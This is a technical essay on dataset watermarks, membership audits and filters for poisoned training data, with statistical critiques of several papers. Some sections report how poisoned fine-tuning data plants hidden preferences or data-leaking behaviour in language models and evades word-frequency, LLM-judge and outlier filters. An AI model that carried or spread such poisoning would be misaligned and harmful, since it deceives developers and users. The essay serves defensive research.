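Calculating J for every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long, so developers estimate it with *MinHash*. A hash function turns each n-gram into a seemingly random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every n-gram in the two documents combined is equally likely to get the smallest number. The documents have the same smallest number if that n-gram occurs in both, so the probability of a match is J.

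One match proves little, so MinHash repeats this with many hash functions. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in many languages, uses 5-grams of words and 14 groups of 8 hash functions. In the usual version of this scheme, two documents count as near-duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

| Overlap J | Chance of a match |
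|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% |

Two copies of a 100-word notice that differ in one word in the middle have 96 5-grams each. The different word affects 5 of them, so the copies' Jaccard similarity (J) is 91/101, or 0.90, and MinHash almost certainly finds the pair. But if two 300-word pages have only a 100-word passage in common, J is 96/496, or 0.19, and MinHash almost never finds them. Exact deduplication would find the shared passage.

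The *FineWeb2* pipeline keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates, so it would reduce 25 copies of a modified document to one. That may ruin a watermark that depends on repetition, but the modification would still be in the data.

### Unusual words, unusual meanings and a model as judge

A developer with clean reference text can look for words that are suspiciously common in the new data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, calculate for each word w

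ratio(w) = f_new(w) / (f_ref(w) + 1/n)

where f_new and f_ref are the word's shares of all words in the new and the reference data, and n is the size of the reference data. The term 1/n prevents division by zero. With a million words in each dataset, a word that occurs 100 times in the new data and 49 times in the reference data has a ratio of 2. If it never occurs in the reference data, its ratio is 100. The filter removes every sample that contains at least one word with a ratio above the threshold. This should work well for a made-up trigger word, but not for ordinary words in an unusual combination.

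Embedding-based detectors compare the meanings of texts. A sentence encoder turns each text into a feature vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It can therefore match texts that describe the same thing in different words, which n-gram filters can't do. The developer can then apply the detectors described for images, such as k-NN or an isolation forest, to these vectors.

A developer can also ask a language model to judge each sample. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues use, GPT-5.1-mini first reads up to 1,000 samples and lists suspicious themes. It then reads samples one at a time and flags those that fit a theme. The informed version replaces the list of themes with a full description of the poisoning method and its purpose. A judge can use information that word counts don't contain, but what it flags depends on its instructions, so a false-positive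 rate measured with one set of instructions may not hold for another.

### Two tests of the same watermark

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes watermarking text with invented facts. The main example is a set of documents about "Heritage Pie", a non-existent Argentine dessert with pheasant, okra and papaya. To audit a model, the owner checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the invented facts than to alternatives, such as the pie coming from France.

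They added three kinds of watermark, one at a time, to 10 million tokens of web text and other documents:

- 10 copies of a random string of 10 characters, inserted into existing documents
- 25 copies of a 100-token English passage ("templated text"), also inserted into existing documents
- 25 different 100-token documents about the same invented facts

Exact deduplication with a minimum match length of 50 tokens missed the random strings, which were far too short, but removed about half of the copies of the templated text. The longest sequence shared by the documents about the pie was "The Heritage Pie is a", which occurred five times. Fuzzy deduplication required an edit similarity above 0.8, meaning that changing one document into the other would take edits to less than 20% of the longer one. The highest similarity between documents was 0.29 for those with random strings, 0.63 for those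 with templated text and 0.48 for those about the pie, so all three watermarks passed this filter.

The third filter was designed to find watermarks. For every sequence of 5, 10 or 20 tokens, Cui and colleagues recorded how often it occurred and how badly a language model predicted it. The random strings and the templated text were far from the rest of the data on these two measures, while the invented facts were in the middle of it. So at least one filter caught each of the older watermarks, and none caught the invented facts. But they judged the third filter by plots of the two measures and didn't report what share of the watermarks or of the clean text it would remove.

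The number of documents matters too. In a later experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 documents about the pie, 40 times as many as in the filter test. If "The Heritage Pie is a" were equally common in those documents, it would occur 200 times instead of 5. A filter that looks for frequent sequences might well detect it, although the larger dataset of 100 million tokens would also contain a greater number of other frequent sequences.

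In *SLIM*, Wu and Cao (2026) tested three filters on invented facts, random characters and their own watermark. The watermark adds several versions of a text that begin alike but continue differently, so a model trained on them makes unusually uncertain predictions about what comes next. The first filter looked for repeated 13-grams. The second compressed the text with zlib, a standard compression program, and flagged passages that barely shrank. The third used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each text was to its nearest neighbours, and flagged texts with extremely high or low similarity.

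Invented facts passed only the zlib filter. These are the verdicts from the two papers together:

| Filter | Random characters | Templated text | Invented facts | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues: exact, 50 tokens | passed | caught | passed | – |
| Cui and colleagues: fuzzy | passed | passed | passed | – |
| Cui and colleagues: frequency and predictability | caught | caught | passed | – |
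| Wu and Cao: repeated 13-grams | passed | – | caught | passed |
| Wu and Cao: zlib compression | caught | – | passed | passed |
| Wu and Cao: similarity of meaning | passed | – | caught | passed |

The similarity result arises because twenty-five documents about the same pie have much the same meaning, however they are worded, and so are each other's nearest neighbours. Cui and colleagues tested only whether the wording stood out. A plain outlier detector might also have missed such a dense group, but Wu and Cao's filter flags unusually high similarity as well as outliers. Real events also produce many documents with much the same meaning, and Wu and Cao don't report how many of those the filter would remove.

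The 13-gram result is more puzzling. If the documents share no sequence longer than five words, no 13-gram can repeat. Wu and Cao must have used different documents about invented facts, perhaps longer or more repetitive ones, but they don't describe how they made them. The surrounding data may also have been different. Their other experiments used abstracts of scientific papers, and a recipe would look much odder among those than it does on the web.

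"Passed all filters" therefore applies only to the documents, filters and thresholds tested. In each paper, the only watermark that passed every filter was the researchers' own, and it was tested only against filters they chose. SLIM, for instance, might do worse on Cui and colleagues' filter for frequency and predictability, because it deliberately starts from text that a language model finds hard to predict. Wu and Cao also concede that a person who reads a few of the SLIM samples may notice something odd. A pass or fail result also omits how much a filter removed. The templated text counts as caught although about half of the copies remained, and neither paper tested whether an audit would still work with the remaining copies.

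### When the poison looks like clean text

Draganov and colleagues tested filters on poisoned fine-tuning data, the prompts and answers that developers use to train an existing language model further. In the main tests, every sample was poisoned, and the answers looked ordinary but gave the trained model a preference for a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

They first ran the filters on positive controls, which are modifications that a working detector should find:

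| Dataset | Word frequencies: poison caught / clean flagged | Judge: poison caught / clean flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up trigger word (basic filters) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Answers that give the model Hitler's persona (informed filters) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Data about Israeli dishes (informed filters) | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Two datasets with coded answers (informed judge) | – | 100% / 0% |
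| Clean data only (basic filters) | – / 3.6% | – / 7.8% |

The controls show that both methods can work, but the word-frequency filter missed every poisoned sample about Israeli dishes, probably because none of the words was unusual enough on its own.

On the new data, no filter flagged more than 6% of the samples:

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
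| Word frequencies | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

When a dataset consists entirely of poison, the share of poison that a filter catches equals the share of data it discards, so the only useful comparison is with a separate clean dataset. The basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of the clean samples and 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The basic judge flagged more of the clean data than of the poison, though it may have been checking for different themes in each dataset. Draganov and colleagues don't give the informed judge's rate on a clean version of the same data, so its 5.8% rate for the United Kingdom could mean either that it detected some of the poison or that it found British associations in ordinary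 answers.

They then trained four models on what was left and asked each one about 50 questions such as "Name your favorite country". The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target. These are averages over the 16 combinations of model and target:

| Treatment of the data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 10% deleted at random | 55.7% |
| Word frequencies | 51.6% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 52.8% |
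| Judge | 53.3% |
| Judge, informed | 47.7% |
| Every answer paraphrased by GPT-5.1-mini | 35.9% |

Models trained on clean data named the target only 0.25% of the time on average, so the preference clearly survived every treatment. For the four filters, this adds little to the detection rates, because removing 5% of an entirely poisoned dataset leaves only poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues report that mixing in clean data can weaken the effect, but a developer would need a lot of trusted data to do this.

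The filters differ by only a few points, which is probably noise, because individual training runs vary too much to rank filters that close together. Without any deletion, the average for the same 16 combinations was 50.7%, which is lower than after random deletion. For one model and target, deleting 10% of the data at random raised the rate from 2% to 35%.

Compared with random deletion, paraphrasing reduced how often models named the target in 15 of the 16 combinations and lowered the average rate by about a third, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions "marginal". With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 80% to 60% for Reagan and from 64% to 44% for Catholicism. The exception was GPT-4.1 mini with the United Kingdom as the target, where it rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing is useful as a partial defence, but models still named the target about a third of the time on average.

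Five further defences, tested only with GPT-4.1 mini, gave these attack success rates:

| Target | 10% deleted at random | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
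| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The first four detectors used features from a public sentence encoder. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE are designed for features from a model trained on the suspicious data, so they might have done better with those.

The classifier was trained on labelled examples of clean data and of all four kinds of poison, an advantage no real developer would have. It still identified the right one of the five classes only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The filter discarded every sample that the classifier didn't label clean, which stopped the attack completely for Stalin.

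The preference for Stalin more likely disappeared because the Stalin data were easier to recognise than because the deletions made the dataset too small for the attack to work. The classifier's F1 score was 0.60 for Stalin and between 0.26 and 0.42 for the other three targets. The filter left 9,346 samples for Stalin, while the preference survived with only 7,549 for Reagan and 4,266 for the United Kingdom. The result comes from a single training run, and a control with the same number of random deletions would have made it more convincing.

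### Small numbers in the OpenMathInstruct test

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems and solutions. The poisoned examples are meant to make the trained model reveal problems that other people contributed. They tried three anomaly detectors for text: CVDD, which learns several typical patterns of normal text; DATE, which trains a network on artificial tasks built from the text; and SIK, which converts embeddings into a form that makes outliers easier to isolate. Each detector scored the instructions alone, the responses alone and the complete pairs, and flagged the 2% with the highest scores.

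Most of these nine tests found no poisoned examples, and Furukawa and Oprea conclude that filtering is largely ineffective. But a random filter that removes 2% of the data would find only about two of 100 poisoned examples, so finding none isn't far below chance.

The numbers are smaller still for the instructions, because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors. They don't list the counts, but the precision and detection rates they report imply them. A detection rate of 38.8% with a precision of 36.9%, for instance, fits 38 hits among 98 distinct poisoned responses and 103 flagged ones. A rate of exactly 40% for the instructions fits two hits out of five. This gives the following numbers of hits:

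| Detector | Instructions (5 poisoned) | Responses (98 poisoned) | Pairs (98 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 38 | 14 |
| DATE | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

A random filter would find none of 98 poisoned items about 13% of the time, and none of five about 90% of the time. With only five poisoned items, the two zeros for instructions are almost no evidence about those filters. The zeros for responses and pairs are more informative. If each item had an independent 3% chance of being caught, a filter would miss all 98 only about 5% of the time, so these filters probably catch less than 3% of such items. That makes them useless at this threshold, but their scores may still contain information. A poisoned response ranked just below the top 2% counts as a miss, just like one ranked last, and an AUROC would have shown the difference.

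CVDD flagged 38 poisoned responses, compared with the two expected by chance, probably because the poisoned responses contain problems while the clean ones contain solutions. More than a third of the flagged responses were poisoned, so a developer reading through them would soon notice something was wrong. Deleting the flagged responses might not be enough, since 60 poisoned ones would remain, and in several of Furukawa and Oprea's experiments 50 poisoned examples had about as much effect as 100. They didn't test this by retraining a model on the filtered data.

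A language model also judged the quality and safety of each pair. It caught four of the 98 poisoned pairs, and its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged about 235 pairs, or 4.6% of the data. A random filter that flagged that many pairs would catch four or five poisoned ones, and one that flagged 2% of the data would catch two.

DATE found only two of the poisoned instructions, for an F1 score of 0.038, but those hits could be more useful than the score suggests. Furukawa and Oprea built the poison from five instructions with 20 examples each. A developer who deleted every example with a flagged instruction would therefore remove 40 of the 100 poisoned examples and roughly 100 clean ones. The F1 score for that deletion would be about 0.34, close to CVDD's best result of 0.378. Two hits are too few to show that DATE would do this reliably. Repetition is a stronger clue, because the reported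 precision implies that there were about 5,000 distinct instructions, so almost all the clean ones occurred only once. Sorting the instructions by frequency before deduplication would have put the five poisoned ones at or near the top.

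## What perfect true- and false-positive rates of an audit mean

An owner who needs a watermark to survive filtering may not care how many modified samples a filter removes, as long as the audit still works. Yuan and colleagues' video audit kept its perfect true- and false-positive rates after filtering with five standard detectors. The strength of this evidence depends on the audit's decision rule, the number of models tested, and what the filters removed.

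### How the video audit decides

Yuan and colleagues modify clips with *Perlin noise*, a computer-generated pattern that imitates irregular natural textures. Their noise changes smoothly from frame to frame. They add it to every frame because a video model usually uses only some of the frames, and the owner doesn't know which.

The owner takes the clips on which the noise has the most effect and randomly picks some to modify and others for the comparison group. A model that never trained on the collection can therefore respond differently to the two groups only by chance.

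The audit then measures how far the suspect model's confidence drops from the original to the noisy version of each clip, and compares that drop with a threshold h. The threshold is the average drop in the comparison group, limited to the range from −0.05 to 0.05. If both confidences are below 1 divided by the number of classes, the model can't recognise the clip and a small drop is uninformative, so the audit replaces it with a value slightly larger than the comparison group's average.

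The audit uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the modified clips by how far their drops are from h, in either direction, and adds up the ranks of the clips whose drops are below h. The audit flags the model if a sum at least that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues report that UCF-101 has 13,320 clips, which they split into a protected and an unprotected part. If the parts are equal, 1% of the protected part is about 67 clips. They also report needing about 250 queries for UCF-101, which fits roughly 60 modified clips and 60 comparison clips at two queries each.

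With 60 modified clips, the ranks add up to 1,830. If the clips fall above and below h at random, the ranks of those below h add up to 915 on average, with a standard deviation of 136. An accusation requires this sum to be at least about 1,231.

### What the filtering test reported

The filtering test used I3D networks trained on UCF-101 as the suspect models. Yuan and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 1.000 after each of the five filters (MSP, k-NN, KL matching, Mahalanobis distance and ViM). They call this result "ideal", which elsewhere in their paper means the false-positive rate was also 0.000.

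Both rates are proportions of models rather than clips. The paper doesn't report how many clips each filter removed or how many of those were modified. It also omits the thresholds and the number of clips used to fit the detectors.

The accuracy of the filtered models would probably have fallen if a filter had discarded a large part of the collection. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy for the other ways of evading the audit that they tested, but not for filtering. Their code doesn't show whether a filter discarded that much either, because the README lists scripts for adding noise, calculating confidences and running the audit, but none for filtering.

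The false-positive rate doesn't show whether the filters found the modified clips. Filtering the protected collection can't affect a model that was never trained on it, and the owner queries that model with the same clips as before. Unless Yuan and colleagues also filtered the other models' training data and retrained those models, all five false-positive rates of zero just repeat the result of the unfiltered experiment.

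### What could produce a perfect score

At least three kinds of filter could leave the audit's true-positive rate at 1.000. The filter might flag few modified clips, it might remove many of them but leave enough for the audit, or it might have such a strict threshold that it removes hardly anything. Here are invented numbers for a collection of 6,000 clips, 60 of them modified:

| What the filter does | Clips removed | Modified clips removed | Modified clips left |
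|---|---|---|---|
| Performs at chance | 600 | 6 | 54 |
| Catches four times as many as chance | 600 | 25 | 35 |
| Removes almost nothing | 6 | 1 | 59 |
| Catches nearly all modified clips | 600 | 57 | 3 |

A simple model of the audit gives an idea of how many modified clips have to remain. Suppose that r of the 60 remain in the training data, and that training on them puts all of their drops below h. The drops of the removed clips fall above or below h at random. The expected sum of ranks is then

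915 + 15.25r

This reaches 1,231 when r is about 21, so with 21 clips left, the audit would flag the model about half the time. It would flag the model about 2% of the time with 3 clips left, about 95% with 32, and about 99% with 35.

The real audit probably needs more clips than this. Some of the remaining clips will have drops above h despite the training, and because h is capped at 0.05, most of the removed clips may have drops above it. Still, a filter that catches four times as many modified clips as chance could plausibly get the same perfect score as one that performs at chance.

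The other experiments suggest that testing I3D on UCF-101 was especially unlikely to reveal a partly successful filter. Yuan and colleagues tried to disrupt the audit by adding noise to the training clips, stopping training early, training the finished model further on similar clips, pruning 40% of the network, and adding noise to its outputs. For I3D on UCF-101, the true-positive rate was 1.000 every time, even though pruning lowered the models' accuracy by 59 percentage points and made them practically useless. Since none of these changes lowered the rate, filtering out a third of the modified clips probably wouldn't either.

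The audit had a smaller margin with other combinations of network and dataset. When the owner modified only 0.5% of the clips in UCF-101, the audit still detected all the I3D models but only 60% of those using another network, TSM. On the smaller HMDB-51 dataset, where 0.5% is about ten clips, it detected roughly 60% to 80% of models, depending on the network. Pruning reduced the detection rate on HMDB-51 to between 10% and 60%. A filtering test with TSM or HMDB-51 would therefore have been more informative.

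The data make it unlikely that any of the filters removed nearly all of the modified clips, but they don't show which of the other three rows of the table applies. Yuan and colleagues' explanation, that the detectors can't find the modified clips effectively, is believable because the noise is faint and the detectors look for clips that differ strongly from ordinary ones. But we would expect the same results from a decent detector with a badly chosen threshold.

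### What ten correct decisions prove

A perfect score from a small number of models can also be luck. Suppose the audit catches a share p of all models trained on the protected data. If the tested models are independent, the probability that it catches all n of them is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that the data leave reasonably plausible is the one at which a perfect score would happen 5% of the time:

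pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact one-sided 95% limit for the true-positive rate. The same argument works for the false-positive rate. If the audit flags a share q of clean models, it will flag none of n clean models with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives an upper limit for q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Models tested, all judged correctly | True-positive rate is at least | False-positive rate is at most |
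|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

For large n, the upper limit is close to 3/n, which is easy to remember.

In their standard set-up, Yuan and colleagues train ten models on protected data. If they did the same for each filter, a true-positive rate of "1.000" means the audit flagged all ten models, and the underlying rate could be as low as 74%. If a filter lowered the underlying rate from 100% to 90%, the audit would still flag all ten 35% of the time.

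Combining the results for the five filters gives 50 correct accusations out of 50, which would raise the limit to 94%. But that limit would apply only to the average over the five filters, and one filter could be much more effective than the rest. The 50 models may also be very similar. For example, if the filters removed almost nothing, the developer trained on practically the same ten datasets five times.

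There is more evidence for the audit without filtering. It made 60 correct accusations and no mistakes across three networks and two collections. If the models were independent, the average true-positive rate over these six combinations would be at least 95%.

### Why 100 audits can count as ten

For each network and collection, Yuan and colleagues report 100 audits of models that weren't trained on the protected data, but these audits cover only ten different models. They made ten published versions of the protected data, each with different modified clips, and used each version to audit all ten models.

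If the 100 audits were independent, the false-positive rate would be at most 3%. But if an innocent model reacts to the noise in an unusual way that makes one audit flag it, audits using the other nine versions of the protected data might well flag it too. In the extreme case, all ten audits of a model always agree, so the 100 audits provide no more information than ten independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 26%.

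The truth is probably somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of audits is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of audits, m is the number of audits per model, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two audits of the same model. With 100 audits and ten per model, a correlation of 0.1 gives about 53 effective audits and an upper limit of 5.5%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 18 effective audits and a limit of 15%. Nobody can estimate the correlation from these results, because there were no false accusations to compare.

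The ten models also resemble one another. Within each test they have the same architecture, and the ten innocent ones are trained on random samples of the same unprotected clips. The I3D and TSM models all start from a network trained on ImageNet. The ten published versions of the protected data also consist almost entirely of the same clips.

The variety of architectures in a test matters because an owner wants to know whether the audit will work on a stranger's model. Suppose an audit always works on 80% of architectures and always fails on the other 20%. A test on ten models with ten randomly chosen architectures would produce a perfect score only 11% of the time. If all ten models shared one randomly chosen architecture, the score would be perfect 80% of the time, and training more models of that architecture would not make the test any better at revealing the audit's failures on others.

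The limits in the table also hold only if the researchers chose the audit's rules before seeing the test results. Yuan and colleagues derived the limit of 0.05 on h from assumed typical values, but they also compared limits between 0 and 0.2 on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, the same collections they used for the main results. Removing the limit made the false-positive rate on UCF-101 much higher, and removing the special rule for unrecognised clips led to false accusations on HMDB-51 too. Both rules are sensible, but the false-positive rate of zero partly reflects how well they suit these two collections.

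The test could at least produce false positives. Yuan and colleagues adapted two image audits to video and ran them on the same models, and one of them wrongly flagged up to 52% of the innocent models in some combinations of network and collection. Their own audit's false-positive rate of zero is a real improvement on that.

### An observed zero and a guaranteed limit

An audit can have a false-positive rate of zero in a test and still be prone to false accusations under other conditions. The video audit has this weakness because it compares the modified clips with an average, and a few clips with very large drops can raise that average well above the typical drop.

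Suppose an innocent model has a drop of 0.06 for nine out of ten clips and 0.80 for the tenth, in both groups. The average drop is 0.134, so 54 of the 60 modified clips have drops below the average. Their ranks add up to 1,485, far above the 1,231 needed for an accusation. Limiting h to 0.05 prevents this mistake, because all 60 clips then have drops above h.

But if the noise affects the model less and the typical drop is only 0.02, 54 clips are below h even with the limit, and the audit accuses an innocent model. Yuan and colleagues found that the limit made more difference for I3D and TSM, which start from pre-trained networks. They suggest that this is because the noise affects these models less. A network trained on far more video might be even less sensitive. None of the innocent models in their main experiment was falsely accused, but this example shows how one could be.

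Yuan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the false-positive rate, under several assumptions about how the drops vary. The bound starts at the 1% significance level and grows with the number of clips whose position relative to h might change because of estimation error, the limit on h or the rule for unrecognised clips. With 60 modified clips, one such clip adds about 18 percentage points and six bring the bound above 100%, so the proof is of little practical help for a test of this size. Yuan and colleagues don't calculate the bound for any of the experiments, and they note that the actual rate may be much lower.

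A better way to get a guarantee is to build it into the watermark. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) does this for text. Its marks are invisible characters, which computers store but don't display. Each mark has a *cue* and a *reply*, and a model fine-tuned on marked documents may learn to produce the reply after the cue.

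The owner receives K random marks, picks one at random and puts it in the documents before publishing them. The other K − 1 marks remain unpublished. In the audit, the owner inserts each mark's cue into the same passages, sends them to the suspect model and counts how often the matching reply appears. The owner accuses the model if the published mark's count is above zero and among the k highest.

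If the model wasn't trained on the marked documents, nothing distinguishes the published mark from the other K − 1. It is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is among the top k is at most

k / K

With 100 marks and k = 1, the audit accuses an innocent model at most 1% of the time, provided ties count against the owner. The argument resembles the one for conformal p-values, with unpublished marks in place of clean calibration samples. It requires no tests on innocent models and holds for any suspect model, regardless of its architecture or how it was trained.

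The guarantee holds only if the owner chooses the mark at random and does not switch to another after seeing the scores. Li and colleagues therefore record a cryptographic commitment to the chosen mark, so that others can later check that it has not changed. Publishing the mark also must not influence the other texts that people write afterwards. This is plausible for invisible characters, but less so for a watermark made of invented facts, which other people might repeat.

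The limit on the false-positive rate applies to each audit separately. If 1,000 owners audit the same innocent model with a limit of 1%, about ten of them could falsely accuse it. The limit also covers only accidental false accusations, so it doesn't protect an honest developer from an owner who forges evidence.

Li and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 96.7% with no false positives. Apart from the number of tests, there is good reason to expect few or no false accusations, because a reply consists of 12 characters from an alphabet of 121, and a model that has never seen it is extremely unlikely to produce it by accident. The guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate is still k/K, so an owner who wants a guarantee of 0.1% needs at least 1,000 marks.

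None of this guarantees that the audit will detect a model trained on the data. The marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning text, but Li and colleagues don't consider developers who deliberately remove them. If developers deleted all invisible characters before training, the audit would catch almost none of them, though the limit on false accusations would still hold.

The video audit could have a similar guarantee, because the owner already assigns clips to the two groups at random (the binomial test in Data Taggants also relies on a random choice, that of the keys' labels). The owner would calculate how much smaller the average drop is in the modified group than in the comparison group. They would then shuffle the clips between the groups, say 999 times, and calculate the difference again each time:

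p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with at least as large a difference) / 1,000

If the owner accuses only models with a p-value of at most 0.01, the false-positive rate is at most 1% for any model that wasn't trained on the collection, including the one with a typical drop of 0.02. The test doesn't need a limit on h or a special rule for unrecognised clips. It might catch fewer of the models that were trained on the collection, but we can't tell from Yuan and colleagues' published results.

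### When one dataset causes most false alarms

An audit can have a low false-positive rate on average but a high one for a particular dataset. One example is the audit in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), which tests without a watermark whether a language model saw a dataset during training.

The audit has a model predict selected words or word parts in a document twice, the second time with extracts from three similar documents placed before the text. If the model wasn't trained on the dataset, the extracts often correct a wrong prediction. If it was, they are more likely to interfere with what it memorized and make a right prediction wrong. The score is based on the share of changed predictions that got worse.

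Lau and colleagues tested 11 models whose training data are public. They set each model's threshold using the other ten, allowing at most 5% false alarms on datasets those ten hadn't been trained on. The audit detected 116 of 129 datasets used in training (89.9%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that weren't (5.0%).

Six of the nine false alarms came from the same dataset, a collection of patents from 2025. Each model was tested on it once, which gives these rates:

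| Unseen data | Decisions | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents from 2025 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| All other datasets | 168 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Total | 179 | 9 | 5.0% |

So the average of 5% describes neither group well. If the owner of the patent collection accused every model this audit flagged, they would accuse more than half of the innocent models in the test. For most other owners, the audit would be safer than the average suggests.

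A likely cause is that nine of the 11 models were trained on the Pile, a large text collection that contains older patents. Patents share many standard phrases, so a model trained on many old ones may respond to new ones as if they had been in its training data. Lau and colleagues don't investigate this, and their other results don't show whether newer examples of other formulaic texts, such as contracts, would cause the same problem.

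The 179 decisions also involve far fewer than 179 datasets. The counts are consistent with 17 unseen datasets for each of the nine models trained on the Pile and 13 of the same datasets for each of the other two. Treating all the decisions as independent would give an upper limit of about 9% for the false-positive rate, but that would mislead someone with a new dataset. Setting the threshold with ten models and testing it on the eleventh shows how well it works on a new model but not on new data, because the datasets are mostly the same.

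The choice of innocent examples can affect the true-positive rate too. The unseen datasets in this test are mostly newer than the seen ones or of a different kind. Lau and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell the two groups apart without querying any of the models, and it reached an AUROC of 72%. Some of the difference between seen and unseen data therefore doesn't depend on what a model was trained on.

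To remove this difference, they fine-tuned models on random selections from 16 datasets, so that chance decided which datasets each model saw. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the audit detected 68% of the seen datasets, compared with 89% in the equivalent calculation for the original models. The two tests used different models and kinds of training, so the drop can't be attributed to removing this difference alone. The audit still worked much better than chance, which is good evidence that it detects training.

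The audit worked less well on commercial models. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had probably seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. The audit was unreliable on two Claude models because they usually answered like an assistant instead of continuing the text. An owner who relied on the rates from the 11 public models would have expected much clearer results.

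Yuan and colleagues avoid the difference between old and new data by taking the protected and unprotected clips from the same collection, but they used only three collections. If one collection in 17 caused many false accusations, as the patents did for Lau and colleagues, a test on three randomly chosen collections would miss the problem 83% of the time.

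## What tests with standard detectors leave out

Even if five standard detectors all miss the modified samples, a developer may still have other ways to find or destroy the modification. In Yuan and colleagues' filtering test, all five detectors relied on the features of a single network, and none was designed to look for the kind of noise the watermark adds. A developer could use another network, build a detector for this watermark, or alter every clip before training instead of looking for suspicious ones.

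### The limit for a single sample

No detector can be perfect if some samples are equally plausible as clean and as modified ones. The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how much room this leaves for detection. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which applies it to AI-written text, gives two equivalent definitions. With P₀ as the distribution of clean samples and P₁ as that of modified ones, and with a sum in place of an integral, they are

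TV = max_A |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| = ½ Σ_x |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|

where A can be any set of samples. Now let A be the set of samples that a filter flags. The filter's true-positive rate is P₁(A) and its false-positive rate is P₀(A), so

TPR − FPR = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV

This is true of every set A, and therefore of every filter, however it computes its scores.

Suppose a detector measures only whether a clip is dark, medium or bright. Of the clean clips, 50% are dark, 30% medium and 20% bright. Of the modified clips, 40% are dark, 30% medium and 30% bright. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences between these shares, or (10% + 0% + 10%) / 2 = 10%. A filter that flags all bright clips catches 30% of the modified clips and 20% of the clean ones. This gap of 10 percentage points is the largest any filter can achieve from brightness alone.

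At a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula allows a true-positive rate of up to 15%, but the best filter in this example achieves only 7.5%, by flagging a random quarter of the bright clips. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues derive a similar limit for the AUROC in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023):

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 10%, no detector can have an AUROC above 59.5%. The best one in the example reaches 56.5%.

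An owner can't use these limits to prove that a watermark is safe, because nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs or video clips. Testing a detector gives only a lower bound on TV. If the detector catches 7% of the modified samples and 5% of the clean ones, TV is at least 2%, but it could be close to 100%.

The limit also depends on what information the detector receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which is about monitoring AI agents for failures, states the limit for any detector that works from a summary of the original data, such as a feature vector. For example, a modification could make half of a clip's pixels slightly brighter and the other half darker by the same amount. If a network's only feature is average brightness, clean and modified clips have the same features. TV is then 0 for any detector that uses this network, even if the pattern is obvious in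 the pixels.

Five detectors that use the same network can all fail because its features contain no trace of the noise, so their five failures are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. If there is a 50% chance that a network's features contain no trace of the noise, there is at least a 50% chance that all five detectors using that network fail. If each detector used a different network and the chances were independent, all five would fail for this reason only about 3% of the time.

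### Many samples judged together

A modification that is nearly impossible to find in one sample can be easy to find in a hundred. Suppose the scores of clean samples follow a normal distribution, and the modification raises a sample's score by a quarter of a standard deviation. TV is again about 10%. Now suppose a contributor has modified either all of their samples or none, and the developer averages the scores. The average of n independent scores varies less than a single score by a factor of √n, so the modification shifts it by 0.25√n of its own standard deviations:

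| Samples averaged | TV | Modified contributors caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 25 | 47% | 35% |
| 100 | 79% | 80% |
| 400 | 99% | more than 99.9% |

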